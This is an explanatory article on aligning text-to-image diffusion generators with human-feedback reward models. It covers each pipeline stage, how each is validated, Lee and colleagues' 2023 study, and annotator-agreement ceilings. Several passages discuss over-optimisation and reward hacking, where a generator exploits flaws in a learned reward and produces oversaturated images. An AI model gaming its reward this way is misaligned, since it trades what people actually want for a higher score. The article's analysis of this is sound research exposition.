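# Aligning image generators with reward models: the stages and how each is validated

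## The four stages and the claim each one makes

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces an image to match a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on very large collections of captioned pictures, and it learns to make images that resemble the training images with similar captions. The results fairly often differ from what the person writing the prompt wanted. For example, a request for two dogs may produce three, or the right colour may appear on the wrong object.

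Aligning an image generator means training it further so that its images come closer to what people want. The usual pipeline has four stages. First, people judge generated images. Second, a developer trains another network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Third, an algorithm adjusts the generator until its images score higher on the reward model. Fourth, people compare the new images with the old ones. The pipeline was already established in language models when *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu et al., 2023) applied it to images.

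Aligning image generators with reward models is now ordinary practice. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, as a necessary stage for any leading image generator. They add that developers have not settled on an algorithm, and count at least seven variants of one method within a single year. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, go through all four stages. They take votes from Arena, a public platform where users compare the outputs of AI models, and fit a reward model to those votes. They then optimise a generator and put the result back on Arena for blind voting.

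### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a set procedure adds increasing amounts of random noise to real pictures until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse this process by estimating what noise to remove from a noisy picture, given the caption and the noise level. To make a new image, the generator starts with pure noise and removes some of it in each of perhaps 40 steps, with the prompt guiding every step. The picture's rough structure appears before its detail, as Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

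Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different image each time. A generator therefore has a distribution of possible images for each prompt, some likely and some rare, and alignment shifts that distribution.

Many recent generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed to move a noisy picture at each moment so that it ends up clean. Lai and colleagues treat flow matching as another view of the same process as diffusion. For alignment, the difference is mostly technical. Standard flow-matching generators add no randomness after the starting noise, so some optimisation methods have to add it so that the generator produces alternatives.

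### One prompt, from label to updated generator

Lee and colleagues use the prompt "two green dogs on the table". Suppose the base model (the generator before anyone optimises it against a reward) makes two images for it. Image A shows two green dogs on a table, slightly blurred. Image B is sharp and well lit, but one of its dogs is brown. A person compares the images and picks A, and that choice is one label.

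This first stage rests on the claim that labels reflect what people want. That claim can be false even if nobody makes a mistake. The same person might have picked B if told to choose the better-looking picture. The label also leaves out how strongly the person preferred A. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) show why this matters with an invented example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey mainly about language models. Outputs of one type are always worth 1 to the judge. Outputs of another type are worth 10 when the judge notices their merit, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average.

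A label comparing images A and B is of little direct use to the generator, because its next images will be different. So the second stage trains a reward model on many labels. The reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, the reward. The commonly used Bradley-Terry model uses the gap between two images' rewards to predict which one a person will choose, and a bigger gap makes the prediction more certain. If A gets 1.4 and B gets 0.3, the gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that a person picks A. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction. A reward of 1.4 therefore has no meaning on its own and isn't comparable to a 1.4 from another reward model.

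The claim at this stage is that the reward model predicts people's labels, including labels it wasn't trained on. The standard measure is preference accuracy, the share of image pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. A reward model can have high accuracy even if the labels are poor. If the labellers cared about sharpness and ignored the dogs, a perfectly accurate reward model would do the same. High accuracy also doesn't show what the reward model responds to, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, many different scoring rules can fit the same correctly labelled data. For example, a network that checks for two green dogs and a network that measures the amount of green might both score A above B. They would score a brown dog on a green table differently, but the labelled data may not include such an image.

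In the third stage, the generator makes new images for the prompt, say eight, and the reward model scores them without further input from the person who picked A. The optimiser, the algorithm that changes the generator, then adjusts the network so that the denoising steps behind the high-scoring images become more likely and the steps behind the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many prompts and rounds. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision, with a single reward at the end of the chain. Wu and colleagues note that this creates a difficulty, because the reward applies only to the finished image, though every step contributed to it. Other optimisers trace the effect of each step on the reward backwards through the chain, or retrain the generator on its own images with extra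 weight on the ones that scored well. Many also penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's distribution of images has moved from the base model's.

The claim for the optimiser is only that it raises the reward it is given. If greener pictures earn more reward, an optimiser that turns the table green has succeeded. Casper and colleagues stress that optimisation can fail even with an accurate reward, since reinforcement learning is often unstable and sensitive to its starting conditions.

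In the fourth stage, people compare an image from the base model with one from the optimised generator, on this prompt and many others, without knowing which generator made which. The optimised generator's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and the claim is that people prefer its images. Developers often use an automatic judge instead of people, which is cheaper but assumes that the judge agrees with people. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) warns that a judge of the same kind as the reward can mislead, and recommends checking images by hand.

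Some methods use only part of the pipeline. Best-of-N selection generates N images and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it uses the reward model without optimising the generator. Direct preference optimisation updates the generator directly from the labelled pairs, without an explicit reward model. This merges the second and third stages, so they cannot be tested separately.

### Why one final score cannot test all four claims

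A win rate of 50%, meaning that people choose the optimised generator no more often than the base model, does not show which stage failed. The labellers may have been asked the wrong question, the reward model may have learned the wrong thing from good labels, or the optimiser may have barely changed the generator. A high win rate does not show that every stage worked well either, because a mediocre reward model can still lead to better images if the optimisation stops early enough.

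*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argues that, for language models, the reward model, the optimised model and the final evaluation are "numerically decoupled", meaning that each has its own measure of success and these measures are not guaranteed to move together. Engineers still tend to assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising.

Looking at the reward and at people's verdict side by side narrows the search.

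| Reward during optimisation | People's verdict on the images | First suspect | A useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not rise | No improvement | The optimiser | Run the same optimiser on a reward that a simple rule computes |
| Rises | No improvement | The reward model or the labels | Collect new labels on the optimised generator's images |
| Keeps rising | Better at first, then worse | Over-optimisation | Have people compare images from several points in training |
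| Rises | Better | None, though faults may be hidden | Test each stage separately |

These are only suspected causes. If the base model never draws two green dogs and the reward gives every failure the same score, even a sound optimiser has no difference between images to work with. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable training under sparse rewards and fragile reward design among the field's main bottlenecks. In the second row, the reward may have risen too little for anyone to see a difference. If the rise was large, new labels help to separate the remaining causes. If the reward model predicts these labels poorly, it is the source of the problem. If it predicts them well and people still see no improvement, the labelling question probably differs from what people care about when they judge the final images.

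Over-optimisation, in the third row, means raising the reward past the point where the images stop improving. It is also called reward hacking when the generator exploits a flaw in the reward. Ban and colleagues describe this in generators they optimised against a preference reward alone. Over-optimisation happens because a reward model learns from a limited set of images, and the optimiser pushes the generator towards images unlike them, where Casper and colleagues expect the reward model to be least accurate.

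Two faults can also mask each other. Suppose a reward model gives far too much credit for saturated colours, but the optimiser is too weak to reach the garish images that would score best. The final pictures look fine, so both stages appear sound. When someone installs a better optimiser, the pictures turn garish and people blame the new optimiser. Casper and colleagues see this as a general problem, because developers mostly judge a reward model indirectly, by optimising against it and inspecting the outputs, so their judgement depends on the algorithm, the computing budget and many other settings.

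Final evaluation can similarly fail to catch errors in the labels. If the labellers glance at small pictures and miss a fifth leg on a dog, evaluators who work the same way will miss it too, and will approve an error that the labels helped to cause. Human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so Casper and colleagues expect failures in the two to be correlated.

As a remedy, Lambert and Calandra propose studying one part while holding another fixed. They also observe that a model can behave in unintended ways even when every part gives good signals. A reward model may be accurate on the base model's images, and an optimiser may be good at raising rewards, but the combination can still fail because the optimiser has moved the generator to images on which nobody tested the reward model.

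### Two senses of "fixed reward"

An experimenter can test the optimiser alone by giving it a fixed reward, meaning one that does not change during the experiment. The term has two different meanings.

One kind of reward is rule-based, meaning that a known procedure computes it. Black and colleagues use the size of the image file after JPEG compression, with every image at 512 by 512 pixels. One task rewards smaller files and another rewards larger ones. Captions rarely mention file size, so users cannot control it through the prompt, which makes the task a convenient test of optimisation. The reward uses no human labels or learned model and measures file size exactly. A rise in reward therefore shows that the optimiser has worked, even though few people want an image for its file size.

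The other is a frozen reward model, a network trained on human judgements whose weights stay fixed during the experiment. Black and colleagues also use one of these, the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images. It retains any errors from its labels and training. A rising score shows that the optimiser can raise it, but whether the images look better depends on the first two stages, which such an experiment holds constant and does not test.

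Some popular rewards combine exact rules with a trained network. GenEval, a benchmark for following prompts, uses an object detector to find the objects in an image, then applies rules about their number, colour and position. According to Bhatnagar, training on automatically checkable rewards of this sort has become a common last step for text-to-image models. GenEval's rules are exact, but the detector is a trained network and can miss objects. A higher reward after training may therefore mean that more images are correct, or only that the detector accepts more of them.

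### The kinds of evidence

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Agreement studies give the same images to several people and measure how often their labels match. Held-out tests check whether a reward model predicts choices it was not trained on, and whether people like the images it selects. Theoretical analyses derive what an ideal optimiser would do with a given reward, while controlled experiments show what real optimisers do when the reward is fixed or when only the reward model varies. Studies of over-optimisation track both the reward and image quality during training. Human evaluation tests the last claim directly, provided that the judges don't know which model made each image and the prompts resemble those that users write.

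## One early study that checked every stage

The 2023 study by Lee and colleagues is small by current standards, but they took measurements at every stage. They also ran a comparison that helps separate the reward model's contribution from the optimiser's.

They built on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which had applied the same pipeline to language models. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's writing. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000, and the optimised models copied whole sentences from the source text. The labellers rated these summaries highly, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers relied on simple rules of thumb, which the models may have exploited.

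### The images and the labels

Lee and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly available diffusion model. They built 2,774 prompts from templates that combined 25 objects with six numbers, nine colours and eight backgrounds. Typical prompts were "four dogs", "a green colored dog" and "two blue dogs in the forest". They reserved five objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) for testing. The base model made 6 or 60 images for each prompt, depending on its type, for a total of 27,528.

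Two people labelled the images, viewing three for the same prompt at a time. They marked an image good if it matched the prompt and bad if it didn't, and skipped any that were hard to judge. Most images were good when the prompt asked only for a colour (70.4%) or a background (66.9%). The base model did much worse on numbers (34.4% good) and on prompts that combined several requirements (35.8%). Overall, Lee and colleagues report 46.5% good, 48.5% bad and 5.0% skipped. Weighting the four categories by their size gives about 43% good and 53% bad, perhaps because the published totals describe the data after the two classes were partly balanced.

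Image generators have since become much better at producing the right number of objects when that number is small. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists an accuracy of 44% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 89% for the recent generator Qwen-Image on GenEval's counting prompts. Large numbers are still difficult. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested nine generation systems and methods and found all of them weak above 50 objects.

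The labels are the least tested part of the study, because Lee and colleagues do not report how often the two labellers agreed. The labellers did have a clear question to answer, since whether a picture shows four dogs depends less on taste than whether it looks good. But the labels contain little information about image quality.

### The reward model and its 80% accuracy

The reward model builds on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. Lee and colleagues fed CLIP's numbers for an image and its prompt into a small additional network, which returns a reward between 0 and 1. They trained this network to minimise the sum of two terms:

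reward loss = average of (y − r)² + λ × prompt-classification loss

Here y is the label (1 for good, 0 for bad), r is the reward, and λ is a weight set to 0.5. The first term alone would push the reward towards the probability that a labeller marks the image good. If people approve 70% of images of a certain kind, a reward of 0.7 gives the smallest average squared error. So this reward has a rough meaning on its own, unlike one from a Bradley-Terry model, where only differences between rewards matter.

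The second term gets more out of each good label. Suppose a labeller approved an image for the prompt "red dog". A simple program writes altered prompts such as "blue dog" and "green dog", and the reward model has to identify the original among them. It does this by turning its rewards for the image under each prompt into probabilities:

P(original prompt) = exp(r₁/T) / [exp(r₁/T) + exp(r₂/T) + … + exp(r_N/T)]

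In this formula, r₁ is the reward under the original prompt, r₂ to r_N are the rewards under the altered prompts, and T is a constant set to 2. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls as the original prompt's reward rises above the others. This teaches the reward model that a picture of a red dog is a poor match for "green dog", although nobody labelled that combination.

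The reward model's preference accuracy on unseen prompts was about 80%, higher than that of CLIP's measure of how well an image fits a text. Dropping the prompt-classification term or halving the number of images per prompt lowered accuracy on both seen and unseen prompts.

The 80% comes from a limited test. The unseen prompts contained new objects but used the same templates, so the test covers generalisation from dogs to tigers but not from templates to the prompts users write. Prompts like these are also fairly easy to score. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports a similar test with new labels. CLIP, which had no training on human judgements, agreed with people on 82% of pairs for colour prompts, 81% for location, 71% for combinations of objects and 66% for counts. On complex prompts from real users, it agreed on only 55%, barely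 better than guessing.

### Training on weighted images

Lee and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. They thought it might produce a better generator but would need much more tuning, so they chose a simpler method, reward-weighted training. The generator learns from a fixed collection of images, and each image counts in proportion to its reward:

training loss = average over generated images of [−r × log p(image | prompt)] + β × average over web pictures of [−log p(picture | caption)]

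Here p(image | prompt) is the probability that the generator makes this image for this prompt. Lowering the first term makes high-reward images more likely, and an image with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a reward of 0.1. This probability is hard to calculate for a diffusion model, so in practice the ordinary denoising error takes its place. Fan and colleagues derive the bound that justifies this substitution.

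The generated images were the labelled ones plus about 16,000 more that only the reward model had scored. The second term, with weight β, maintains the generator's ability to produce ordinary images by training it on 625,000 web pictures that an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality had selected.

The base model produced all the generated images in the training set. The generator never receives a reward for an image it makes during training. Fan and colleagues later criticised the method for this, because it can only imitate the better images that the base model already produces.

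### Reward rose and realism fell

The average reward on 120 test prompts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. This is direct evidence for the third claim, that the optimiser raises the reward it is given. If the reward is read as a probability, 0.79 would mean that a labeller would approve about four in five of the new images. Nobody checked this, because the people in the final evaluation compared sets of images instead of marking each image good or bad.

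To find out whether the images had become less realistic, Lee and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). FID compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. The next step is to calculate the mean of these lists for each set, and also their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With m and C for the mean and covariance of the real images, and m′ and C′ for the generated ones, the formula is:

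FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real images, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better. A generator that makes excellent but very similar images still gets a poor score.

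Lee and colleagues calculated FID with 40,504 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The captions are unlike the templates, so the result shows how the training affected the generator's other abilities. The researchers also left out parts of the training data to see what each part contributed.

| Images used in training | Average reward on the test prompts | FID on MS-COCO (lower is better) |
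|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Human-labelled images only | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| Labelled and unlabelled generated images | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| Both, plus web pictures | 0.79 | 16.76 |

The last two rows have the same average reward but very different FIDs, so someone who looked only at the reward would think the two generators equally good. The web pictures restored more than half of the lost realism without lowering the average reward. The reward model was the same in each case, so much of the loss came from how Lee and colleagues trained the generator.

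FID is only a rough guide to how good images look to people. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranked six generators by human judgement and by FID, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.09. They used different prompts, which may explain part of the mismatch. FID has also become less informative as generators have improved. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent generators have a better FID than real photographs held back from the reference set, although people can still easily tell their images from real ones. In Lee and colleagues' study, the jump in FID from 13.97 to 26.59 probably reflects visible damage, and the sample images from that version do look worse. The smaller rise to 16.76 is harder to interpret without human judgements.

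### What the raters preferred

For the final evaluation, Lee and colleagues used 120 prompts, half with objects that were absent from the labelled data. Nine raters compared four images from the tuned generator with four from the base model, without knowing which were which. They chose the better set, or called a tie, on alignment (how well the images match the prompt) and on fidelity (image quality). On alignment, the tuned generator won at least seven of the nine votes for 50% of the prompts. The other 50% includes ties and narrow wins as well as defeats.

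Fidelity got slightly worse by the same measure. The base model won at least seven votes for 15% of the prompts and the tuned generator for 10%. But the average votes on the seen prompts favour the tuned generator. It received 54% of the fidelity votes on colour prompts, against 28% for the base model, and was also slightly ahead on counts and backgrounds. These averages have spreads of 31 to 39 percentage points, apparently between raters, so the raters disagreed a great deal about which images looked better.

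For certain prompts, the tuned generator made oversaturated, unphotographic images, and it sometimes duplicated objects or made images that were too alike. Lee and colleagues suspect that the oversaturation came from the labels, because similar images had received good marks in the training data. They had asked the labellers mainly whether an image matched its prompt, so an oversaturated picture of four dogs could count as good.

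### Selecting images without training

In the most informative test, Lee and colleagues did not train the generator. They had the base model make 16 images for each prompt and kept the four with the highest reward, a form of best-of-N selection. Raters compared these with four random images from the same model. The selected images won at least seven votes on alignment for 46% of the prompts, with no loss of fidelity.

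The tuned generator had reached 50% against the base model. With 120 prompts, the difference between 46% and 50% is about five prompts, which could easily be chance. The two percentages also come from separate comparisons, each with its own images and ties, so subtracting one from the other does not give the optimiser's share of the improvement. They do show that most of the gain in alignment is available without an optimiser. Selection works only if the reward model can tell better images from worse ones, so the 46% is good evidence that it can, at least on images from the base model and prompts of this kind.

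Lee and colleagues also compared the tuned generator directly with selection. On alignment, the tuned generator won at least seven votes for 20% of the prompts (about 24) and selection for 10% (about 12). On fidelity, the tuned generator did so for 3% (about 4) and selection for 20% (about 24). If the two methods were equal, a split at least as uneven as the one on alignment would occur by chance about once in 15 tries, and one at least as uneven as that on fidelity about once in 5,000. The tuned generator's advantage in alignment is therefore less certain than its disadvantage in fidelity.

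The average votes, which include the prompts where raters disagreed, complicate this result.

| Prompts | Alignment votes: tuned / selected | Fidelity votes: tuned / selected |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, seen objects | 34% / 27% | 41% / 28% |
| Count, seen objects | 33% / 35% | 33% / 42% |
| Background, seen objects | 32% / 24% | 36% / 36% |
| Colour, unseen objects | 40% / 23% | 39% / 33% |
| Count, unseen objects | 53% / 27% | 26% / 52% |
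| Background, unseen objects | 34% / 22% | 33% / 38% |

The remaining votes were ties. Averaged over the six groups, fidelity is nearly even, at 35% for the tuned generator and 38% for selection. The large gap of 3% to 20% therefore comes from prompts where most raters agreed, usually that the selected images looked better.

The tuned generator has both its largest lead in alignment and its largest deficit in fidelity on prompts that ask for a number of unseen objects. Selection is weak on such prompts because it can only choose from images the base model makes. If the base model gets a prompt right one time in three, 16 attempts will include at least four correct images about 83% of the time. If it succeeds one time in ten, the figure drops to 7%, and even a perfect reward model would usually have to include wrong images in a set of four. Training can make rare successes more common, so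 the optimiser may have contributed something here that selection could not.

The comparison also helps locate the cause of the lost fidelity. Both methods used the same reward model and therefore the same labels, which lacked information about quality. Selection did no harm because it only chose among images that the base model would have made anyway. Fidelity fell only after training, so the labels alone did not cause the loss, though better labels might still have prevented it.

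Lee and colleagues left out several measurements that would have made the optimiser's role clearer. They did not report the average reward of the selected images, which would show whether training raised the reward further than selection did. They mentioned that selection could also be applied to the tuned generator, but did not test this. They also did not train a version in which every image had equal weight, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training on attractive web pictures and not from the reward.

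Selection generates 16 images for every four it keeps, each time someone enters a prompt, and the votes don't measure this extra computation. Training is done only once, so a tuned generator could still be worth having even if it only equalled selection.

Later tests of reward weighting gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that people preferred the untuned model on real user prompts. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained on about 1.5 million such prompts and ranked reward weighting second of five methods.

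A newer optimiser compares more favourably with picking the best of several images. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by reinforcement learning, on 398 new GenEval-style prompts. A single image from the tuned version was correct more often, by 9.3 percentage points, than the best of 16 base-model images as chosen by a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The gap was widest for prompts that specify where objects should be. One image from the tuned version was correct for 92% of those prompts, while a person looking through eight base-model images found a correct one for only 52%.

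## Agreement studies of the human labels

Lee and colleagues did not report how often their two labellers agreed, so readers can't tell how many of their reward model's mistakes were really faults in the labels. Low agreement can mean that labellers are careless, that the images are hard to tell apart, or that tastes differ. In each case it limits how accurate a reward model can be, because a label that depends on who gave it is partly unpredictable.

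### What each way of collecting feedback loses

Good/bad labels like those of Lee and colleagues don't distinguish between good images. Ratings, such as scores from 1 to 7, are finer, but one person's 5 may be another's 6. Comparisons avoid that problem because a labeller only picks the better of two images. However, they don't record how much better it is or whether either image is good, so a choice between two terrible images looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones.

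A forced choice also records a tie as a preference and omits the reason for the choice. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, stores a criterion with each comparison and has a version that allows the answer "tie". For the two green dogs, such a record could show that image A matches the prompt better and image B is sharper.

Rankings produce many comparisons quickly, since ranking four images gives six and ranking nine gives 36. But these comparisons are not independent. A labeller who overlooks an extra leg on one of nine images may get up to eight comparisons wrong.

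Live services provide feedback without hired labellers. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gathered users' choices from Midjourney, a commercial generator that makes four images for each prompt. The user who picks a favourite also wrote the prompt and knows what it meant, whereas a hired labeller has to guess. Each pick shows that the user preferred one image to the other three, but not how those three compare.

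Ban and colleagues had about 5 million votes from Arena, on images from more than 100 generators. A live site normally gets only one vote per pair, because users bring their own prompts, so its owners cannot calculate agreement between voters. They may also know little about the voters. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, make this criticism of Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of 584,000 choices by users of a web application. They also found that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the data.

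### How Xu and colleagues labelled images for ImageReward

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model ImageReward on the judgements of hired annotators. They used an algorithm to pick 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from real users and the images those prompts produced. After two months, the annotators had produced valid labels for 8,878 of the selected prompts, with four to nine images each, which gave 136,892 compared pairs.

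Annotators first noted the prompt's category and any problems, such as unclear meaning or violent content. They then scored each image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity (freedom from errors such as a unicorn with two horns). Finally, they ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. This limit makes annotators draw distinctions, but with nine images it also forces exactly four ties. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's own scores, so the rankings can't serve as an independent check on the scores.

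The criteria often conflict. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than match to the prompt, but to prefer the image that matches the prompt better if it is only slightly worse in the other respects.

Prospective annotators studied these instructions and took a test, and the team rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. Quality inspectors then checked every label and reassigned invalid ones to another annotator. But only one person labelled each prompt, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

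### Agreement on 778 pairs

To measure agreement, Xu and colleagues used 40 other prompts with 778 pairs of images. Two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time on average, and two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the annotators were less than a third of the way from chance to complete agreement. They had also passed a test of agreement to be hired, so two untested people would probably agree less.

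The difference between researchers and annotators may not be real, because the researchers' figure has a spread of 11.1 percentage points and the annotators' has a spread of 5.6. The 778 pairs also provide less information than 778 independent pairs would, because about 19 pairs share each prompt.

### The most accurate a reward model could be

Suppose that every pair has a truly better image, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

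agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q, and assuming that annotators do better than chance, gives:

q = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

An agreement of 65.3% implies that each annotator picks the better image with probability q of about 0.78. Both annotators are right on about 60% of pairs and both wrong on about 5%. A perfect reward model always picks the better image, so its preference accuracy against a single annotator's labels would be about 78%. Because this is the ceiling, ImageReward's accuracy of about 65% is less poor than it would be if 100% were achievable.

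Xu and colleagues also compared individuals with the majority view of a group of annotators, which allows a rough check of the calculation. If the group had three members, the calculation predicts that a researcher would agree with the majority 74% of the time, and the reported figure is 73.4%. For an annotator, it predicts 71%, but the reported figure is 53.9%. It is strange that annotators agree less with the majority than with one another, so the 53.9% may reflect an error or an unusual method of calculation.

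The ceiling of 78% also depends on q being the same for every pair, which is unlikely. At the opposite extreme, 30% of pairs are so clear that everyone picks the same image, and annotators choose at random on the other 70%. Two annotators would still agree 65% of the time, on all the clear pairs and half of the rest. But a perfect reward model would match a single label only 65% of the time, because it cannot predict random choices.

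Every mixture of easy and hard pairs lies between these extremes. To see why, write d = 2q − 1 for each pair, so that d is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a clear case. Then:

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

Because d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. The annotators' 65.3% agreement therefore means the ceiling is between 65% and 78%. The ceiling for ImageReward's test may be higher, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

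If tastes differ, neither image in a pair is better for everyone. The formulas still work if q is the share of people who prefer the more popular image, but the ceiling then reflects differences in taste rather than labelling mistakes. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the more painterly of two images and 40% always prefer the more photographic one. Two people picked at random agree 52% of the time, and the ceiling is 60%. A reward model given each labeller's taste could match every label. An ordinary reward model gives each image one score for everybody, so it can match at most 60% of the labels, by scoring the more painterly image higher.

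Whether annotators disagree because of errors or taste matters when someone decides whether to pay for more labels. If q is 0.78 on every pair and errors are independent, the majority of three annotators picks the better image 87% of the time and the majority of nine 97%. More labels do not settle a difference of taste, but they show how large it is. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish errors from taste, because careless people contradict themselves more often than people with firm tastes. These studies measure agreement between different people, which cannot separate the two.

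### Agreement depends on which images people compare

For Human Preference Score v2, a later reward model, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors without special training in art. One contractor ranked each group of images in the training data, but ten ranked each of the 400 groups in the test data. Each group contained images from nine generators, and a quarter of the groups also had a real photograph. Wu and colleagues could therefore calculate agreement for each pair of generators, and it ranged from 61.6% to 93.1%.

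The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against some of its rivals, with the ceilings that follow from the formulas above.

| Stable Diffusion 2.0 compared with | Agreement | Ceiling for a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.2% | 65% to 78% |
| Real photographs | 65.8% | 66% to 78% |
| DALL·E 2 | 66.0% | 66% to 78% |
| FuseDream | 83.6% | 84% to 91% |
| GLIDE | 93.1% | 93% to 96% |

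Wu and colleagues found that annotators agree less when the two images come from generators of similar quality. When one generator is much weaker, almost everyone can see that the other's image is better. A dataset can therefore reach high agreement by including many such pairs, so its average agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of pairs.

During optimisation, the reward model usually compares images that one generator made for the same prompt. These tend to be close in quality, so the lower agreement figures are more relevant. The images in DiffusionDB also came from Stable Diffusion, and agreement among Xu and colleagues' annotators was 65.3%. This is almost the same as the 65.2% agreement on comparisons between two versions of Stable Diffusion, although the labellers and prompts were different.

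### Higher figures in newer datasets

Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for their dataset, HPDv3, and 59.9% for the dataset of Wu and colleagues. In HPDv3, 9 to 19 people judged most pairs. Ma and colleagues define convergence only loosely, as agreement among annotators on images for the same prompt. It must differ from the pairwise agreement that Wu and colleagues measured, because all of Wu and colleagues' figures are above 59.9%. HPDv3 also covers a wider range of quality, from old generators to carefully selected photographs, so some of the increase may come from easier pairs.

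Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) report much higher agreement in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models. Their annotators agreed on 95.3% of text-to-image pairs, but only after several rounds of filtering. Nine AI models first judged each pair twice, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts matched. This should lower human agreement because it removes easy pairs. Three people then rated each remaining pair on a scale from a clear win for one image to a clear win for the other. The researchers removed pairs with widely split ratings, an average near the middle or a majority for a tie. About half of the pairs across their three image-generation tasks remained.

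This kind of filtering can produce high agreement even when the labels are meaningless. If three people toss coins instead of looking at the images, all three will match on about a quarter of the pairs, and keeping only those pairs gives 100% agreement. Hu and colleagues' filters were milder, and clear cases are useful for testing reward models. But the company that supplied the annotators also reviewed disagreements and corrected some judgements, so the final labels were not independent. The 95.3% applies only to the pairs that remained after filtering and doesn't measure how often people agree about images in general.

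### What agreement cannot show

People can agree because they make the same mistake. In one example from HPDv3, annotators took between 1.3 and 22.8 seconds over a pair, averaging 9.6, so most of them could easily miss the same small error. Shared mistakes raise agreement. They also raise the calculated ceiling, because a reward model that has learned them will match the labels.

Instructions can have the same effect. Ma and colleagues told annotators to judge images by detail, artistry and overall appeal as well as by how well they matched the text. Annotators following those instructions could unanimously choose the sharp picture with the brown dog, while annotators following Lee and colleagues' instructions could unanimously choose the blurred one with two green dogs. Letting people use their own criteria does not solve this. Ban and colleagues found that Arena votes, which are cast this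 way, contain only weak information about whether an image includes everything the prompt asked for.

Who the annotators are also matters, because a group may agree well internally and still differ from the people who wrote the prompts. In HPDv3, 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. Xu and colleagues' annotators worked with machine translations of the prompts into Chinese, and their instructions on nudity refer to Chinese cultural norms. The annotators could look up unfamiliar artists and styles, or score the image without understanding every word. Detecting a difference between annotators and users requires labels from a different group or from the users themselves.

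### Filtering people, votes and pairs

Developers filter labels because careless ones slow down training, but most filters cannot distinguish carelessness from an unusual opinion. Ma and colleagues tested candidate annotators on 20 pairs that professional artists had already judged, and required at least 16 matching answers. Someone who guesses would pass about once in 170 attempts, so the test works well against carelessness. However, it also selects for the artists' taste, since a careful person who agrees with the artists on 80% of such pairs would pass 63% of the time, while an equally careful person who agrees on 65% would pass only 12% of the time.

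Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts from the Arena data before training their reward model. Who is removed as careless depends on the rule: checking for voters who always choose the image on the left would catch people who are not looking, but excluding everyone who often disagrees with the majority would also remove people with minority tastes. The team separately filtered the prompts used in optimisation, dropping short prompts and those not in fluent English, so the generator was trained less on the kinds of prompts some real users write.

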